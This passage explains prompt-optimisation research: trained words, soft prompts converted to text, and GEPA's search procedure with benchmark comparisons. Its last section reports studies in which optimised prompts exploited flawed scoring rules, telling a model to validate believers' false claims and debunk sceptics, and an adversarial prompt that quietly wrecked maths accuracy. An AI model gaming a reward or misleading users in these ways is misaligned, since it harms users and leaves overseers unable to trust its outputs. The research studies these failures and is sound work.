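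A high score doesn't prove that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it called for a random word or a string of characters, while the training answers were factually wrong or badly flawed replies to the question. Random characters are also a wrong answer, so the scoring model rated them highly. Some descriptions may also come from Gemma's behaviour rather than its explanations. Gemma tends to use "like" a lot when answering questions about the word that makes it do so, and Gemini could have based its description on that.

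Some synonyms worked although no person would have guessed them. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are ordinary English words, but someone reading "lack" in a prompt would not expect shorter answers.

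The study also compared trained words with demonstrations on five of the behaviours. With ten examples in the prompt, each showing a good answer and a usual one, Gemma closed 46% of the difference on average. With the trained words it closed about 100%, but each word had 2,100 training examples, so the comparison is unequal. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% with ten examples, which also suggests that the value of demonstrations depends on the model.

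Training the new words in a single phrase made them less flexible. When the request used other wordings, they closed 75% of the difference, compared with 96% after training with sixteen wordings. The April 2026 report suggests that a model can describe a new word only because of the surrounding sentence, and the report's results with frames support this.

### Writing out a soft prompt after training

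*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the September 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon and Apple, trained its soft prompts without a frame, then turned them into written instructions. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well the model finds objects in images from 20 fields.

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 10.8 with only the names of the objects, 12.5 with the written instructions and 14.7 with the soft prompts those instructions came from. The instructions therefore kept less than half of the soft prompts' gain over names alone. Most of what remained came from the model's own descriptions of the images, since instructions written without the soft prompt did almost as well. The soft prompt helped most on aerial images, adding 4.1 points, and on documents, adding 2.6.

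The group moved both versions to a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, where text should have an advantage because it doesn't depend on one model's embeddings. The original vectors beat the written instructions on 18 of the 20 datasets, with an average of 11.6 against 9.3. In a separate comparison, the newer model averaged 9.9 with no soft prompt and 10.7 with the vectors, which helped on 13 datasets and hurt on seven. The written instructions may therefore have done worse than no soft prompt (9.3 against 9.9), but the study gives two different averages for the moved vectors, 11.6 and 10.7, so scores from the two comparisons may not be comparable.

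These vectors transferred better than those of Wang, Xu and colleagues, which did worse than no soft prompt when moved from a two-layer Llama to the full model. But the gain after transfer was only 0.8 points, compared with 3.9 points on the vectors' own model.

### Searching for better instructions

A developer can avoid the translation problem by optimising the text itself. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method in which a language model reads records of its own or another model's mistakes and rewrites the prompt. It needs labelled examples and a way to score answers, but no gradients, so it works on closed models. It proceeds as follows:

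1. The program divides the examples into a training set and a validation set, and scores a simple starting prompt on every validation item.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool of those found so far. For each validation item, it notes which prompts have the best score, drops any that another prompt matches or beats everywhere, and draws one of the rest at random. Prompts that lead on more items have a higher chance.
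3. It runs the chosen prompt on a small batch of training items and records the model's reasoning, answers and scores, along with written feedback such as an error message.
4. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
5. The program runs the new version on the same batch. If the score rises, the new prompt joins the pool and the program scores it on the whole validation set.
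6. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In the news task, the feedback might be that a report on a football club's debts belongs under Business. The next prompt could then include the rule that stories about a company's finances are Business even when the company is a sports club. One such rule can correct the labels of many stories, while a demonstration shows a single case.

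Step 2 keeps prompts that do well on a few unusual items even if their average score is lower. This raised Qwen3 8B's average score across four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always rewrote the best prompt so far.

The next table compares GEPA with two alternatives on Qwen3 8B. MIPROv2 searches for instructions and demonstrations together. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, here through LoRA.

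| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
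| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA did best on every task except AIME. It ran the system on 1,839 to 7,051 items per task, while GRPO used 24,000. With GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2 and cost $86 for all six tasks. MIPROv2 reached 58.7, and its prompts were up to 9.2 times as long because they included demonstrations. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points without any changes.

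Scoring new prompts on the validation set takes most of the compute. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reduces the number of full validations from 30 to 20, and the best result came from one of its variants in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

Later tests of GEPA have been less favourable. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran it on two newer models. On 250 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from giving complete answers in a form the scoring program accepted, much like the gains from short soft prompts on benchmarks.

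On HotpotQA, GEPA didn't help either model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt. A better prompt had less to improve in this test than in the original, because the model was given ten paragraphs to choose from instead of having to search for articles.

A search can also pick a prompt that was merely lucky on the validation set. If k prompts are all equally good, the best of them will still appear to beat the starting prompt by roughly

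(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation items and σ is the standard deviation, across items, of the difference in score between two prompts. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt was only 1.3 points ahead on the validation set, and on new questions it fell 0.8 points behind. Developers therefore need a separate set of test items that the search never uses.

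The Carnegie Mellon and Apple study compared soft prompts with methods that search for text prompts, using one frozen model and ten labelled images for each dataset. Among the search methods, GEPA averaged 11.6 and DetPO, which was designed for finding objects, averaged 12.5. The soft prompts averaged 14.2 and used one to three virtual tokens, while the text prompts were hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Each figure comes from a single run. Fields such as aerial photography may suit soft prompts because the relevant visual details are hard to put into words.

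### When readable instructions have other effects

People can read an instruction and still fail to predict its effect, as harmful sets of correct demonstrations have already shown. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt for GPT-5 Mini combined an instruction to answer the question in a set format with statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the format instruction instead of writing a number. The original prompt contained the same placeholder without causing this problem, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect it.

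Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested whether GEPA's prompts reveal bad behaviour that the search has encouraged. They used three deliberately flawed scoring rules. One rewarded the model for agreeing with the false beliefs of users who trusted AI and for correcting users who were sceptical. GEPA's prompt explicitly described how to exploit this flaw, telling the model to sort users into sceptics and believers, debunk the sceptics' claims and validate the believers' claims.

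In all three settings, when a prompt often led the model to exploit the flaw, it usually described how to do so. Models that had learned the same behaviour through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. When a language model deleted those instructions from GEPA's prompts, the exploits became less frequent and the answers generally improved by the standard the researchers cared about.

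Some harmless-looking instructions left in the prompt still caused some of the bad behaviour. One told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make it support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another told the model that it was a logic engine working with a grading script, and it then copied the script's wrong answers more often. Biddulph and colleagues think a careful person could spot such phrases. But if the model already exploits a flaw without being told to, nothing pushes the search to write an instruction for it, so there is nothing in the prompt to spot.
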